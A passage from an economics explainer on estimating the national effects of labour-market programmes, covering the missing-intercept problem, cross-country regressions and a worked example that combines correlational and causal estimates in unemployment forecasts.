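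*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) estimates the local and national effects together. Suppose we know the local multiplier, and we know that a national spending shock raises spending more in Virginia than in Wisconsin. We then know how the gaps in spending and output between the two states should move when such a shock occurs. We can use a statistical model to look for quarters or years in which many regions moved apart in this pattern, infer the size of the national shock from them, and then measure how national output responded. The method assumes that the underlying shocks are uncorrelated and that a few common factors account for how regions move together.

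How much we can learn from this depends on the data. With Nakamura and Steinsson's annual state data, Matthes and colleagues could estimate the spending shocks precisely but learned relatively little about the national multiplier. With quarterly county data, they found large and significant effects of stock-market wealth on national employment and total wages. *Global factors for local shocks in a data-scarce environment* (2026) also combines national and local information, in a study of public spending in Italian regions. It allows each region to respond differently and uses more instruments than it needs, so its assumptions can be tested against the data. But it studies the effect of regional spending, and the question of γ would remain for a national programme.

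### Regressions on national totals

A researcher could avoid the missing intercept by comparing whole countries. If a programme only moves jobs from one person to another, national unemployment does not change, so a regression of national unemployment on programme spending already accounts for displacement. Escudero did this for 31 advanced countries between 1985 and 2010 and found that spending on training, hiring incentives and direct job creation went with lower unemployment and higher employment, especially among low-skilled people. Earlier country comparisons had disagreed. A 1991 study by Richard Layard and co-authors found that such programmes reduced long-term unemployment, but the OECD argued in 1993 that the results were not robust enough to support a conclusion.

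Governments tend to spend more on these programmes when unemployment is high, so a programme that works well can appear to do nothing. This is the same problem as in Haavelmo's two equations. If a crisis instead forces governments to cut programmes, the programmes look more effective than they are. Measuring spending per unemployed person can have a similar effect, because that figure falls automatically when unemployment rises, even if the budget stays the same.

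Escudero recognises that this problem has weakened many earlier studies and tries to address it. But national spending is never assigned at random, so anyone using such estimates has to judge whether the controls account for the effect of unemployment on spending. The French experiment provides much more convincing causal evidence, but only for one programme in one country and with wide margins of error.

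### Combining a correlation with a causal effect

A forecaster with an estimate of the effect on the total does not have to choose between it and the old regression. In the earlier training example, the ministry funded more places when labour demand was weak. The regression slope was +0.5, although each unit of places lowered unemployment by half a point. Now suppose the ministry keeps its usual rule and also adds some places for an unrelated reason, such as a grant that it won by lottery. Total places are

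x = R + d,

where R = z + v is the usual response to weak demand, z, and d is the addition. The forecaster sees R and d separately but does not see z. Unemployment is still

y = −0.5(R + d) + 2z + e.

The usual places reveal something about demand: on average, z is half of R. The addition reveals nothing about it, so E[z | R, d] = R/2. Substituting this gives the best forecast,

E[y | R, d] = −0.5R − 0.5d + 2(R/2) = 0.5R − 0.5d.

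A place raises the unemployment forecast if it is part of the usual response and lowers it if it is part of the addition. If R and d are both 2, the usual places raise the forecast to one point above average and the additional places lower it by one point, so the forecast is average unemployment. Applying the old regression to all four units would give a forecast two points above average, while applying the causal effect to all four would give a forecast two points below.

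If d has a variance of 1, the error variances are as follows.

| Forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Correlation for the usual places, causal effect for the addition (0.5R − 0.5d) | 3 |
| New regression on total places (x/6) | 3.67 |
| Average unemployment, ignoring places | 3.75 |
| Old regression on total places (0.5x) | 4 |
| Causal effect for all places (−0.5x) | 5 |

The combined forecast is as accurate as the old regression was before the ministry added any places. A new regression on the total number of places does worse even with unlimited data, because it fits one coefficient to two kinds of variation.

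Wolf divides government purchases in the same way, into a systematic response to the state of the economy and deviations from it. The division is often difficult in practice because the forecaster has to know what the ministry would have funded without the addition. Suppose the usual rule calls for 2 units, and the ministry announces 2 extra but cuts the ordinary budget by 0.5 without announcing it. The records then show R as 1.5 and d as 2, which overstates the addition and makes the cut look like a sign of strong demand. These figures give a forecast of −0.25. The true values are 2 for R and 1.5 for d, which give the correct forecast of +0.25.

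The addition also has to be unrelated to demand. If the ministry adds places because officials have private information about a coming slump, d helps predict the slump as well as affecting unemployment directly. For example, let d = z + n, where n is independent noise with variance 1. The best forecast becomes R/6 + d/6, so a larger addition raises predicted unemployment even though its causal effect is to lower unemployment.

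The coefficient on d has to be the effect on the regional total, which depends on displacement. If extra training only changes who gets the jobs, as in the example with 100 vacancies, that coefficient is zero and the best forecast is 0.5R. The coefficient on R does not need correcting, because the agency estimated it from past regional totals, which already include any displacement that the usual places caused. If the true effect of the addition is between −0.5 and zero, a forecaster who is unsure about displacement can still do better than the old regression by ignoring the addition. This gives an error of at most 0.5d from this source, while applying the old slope to d gives an error of at least 0.5d.

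Uncertainty about the effect matters more for large additions. A standard error of 0.3 in the estimate adds 0.09d² to the variance of the forecast error. When d is 2, this adds 0.36, which is small beside the variance of 3 that would remain anyway, but when d is 10 it adds 9. The estimate should also come from conditions and a horizon similar to the forecast's. An estimate from a strong labour market could greatly overstate the effect in a recession, and one measured after several years may leave out the displacement that occurs before firms have had time to create new jobs.

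Everything else must continue as before. The ministry must keep setting R by the old rule, and people must not change their behaviour because they expect more additions, which is the concern of the Lucas critique. A single grant is unlikely to change behaviour, but jobseekers may start to wait for a place if extra ones appear every month. Forecasts for later months can also go wrong if the ministry responds to unemployment itself. When the addition lowers unemployment, the ministry funds fewer usual places the next month, and a forecaster who applies the old slope to R will mistake the programme's success for strong demand.

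If the additions continue and these conditions hold, the agency can eventually estimate the additions' effect from its own monthly totals by regressing unemployment on R and d separately. The coefficient on d will include displacement without any adjustment. With the variances above, however, its standard error after 48 months is still about 0.25, half the size of the effect, so the agency would have to rely mainly on experiments like the French one for the first few years.
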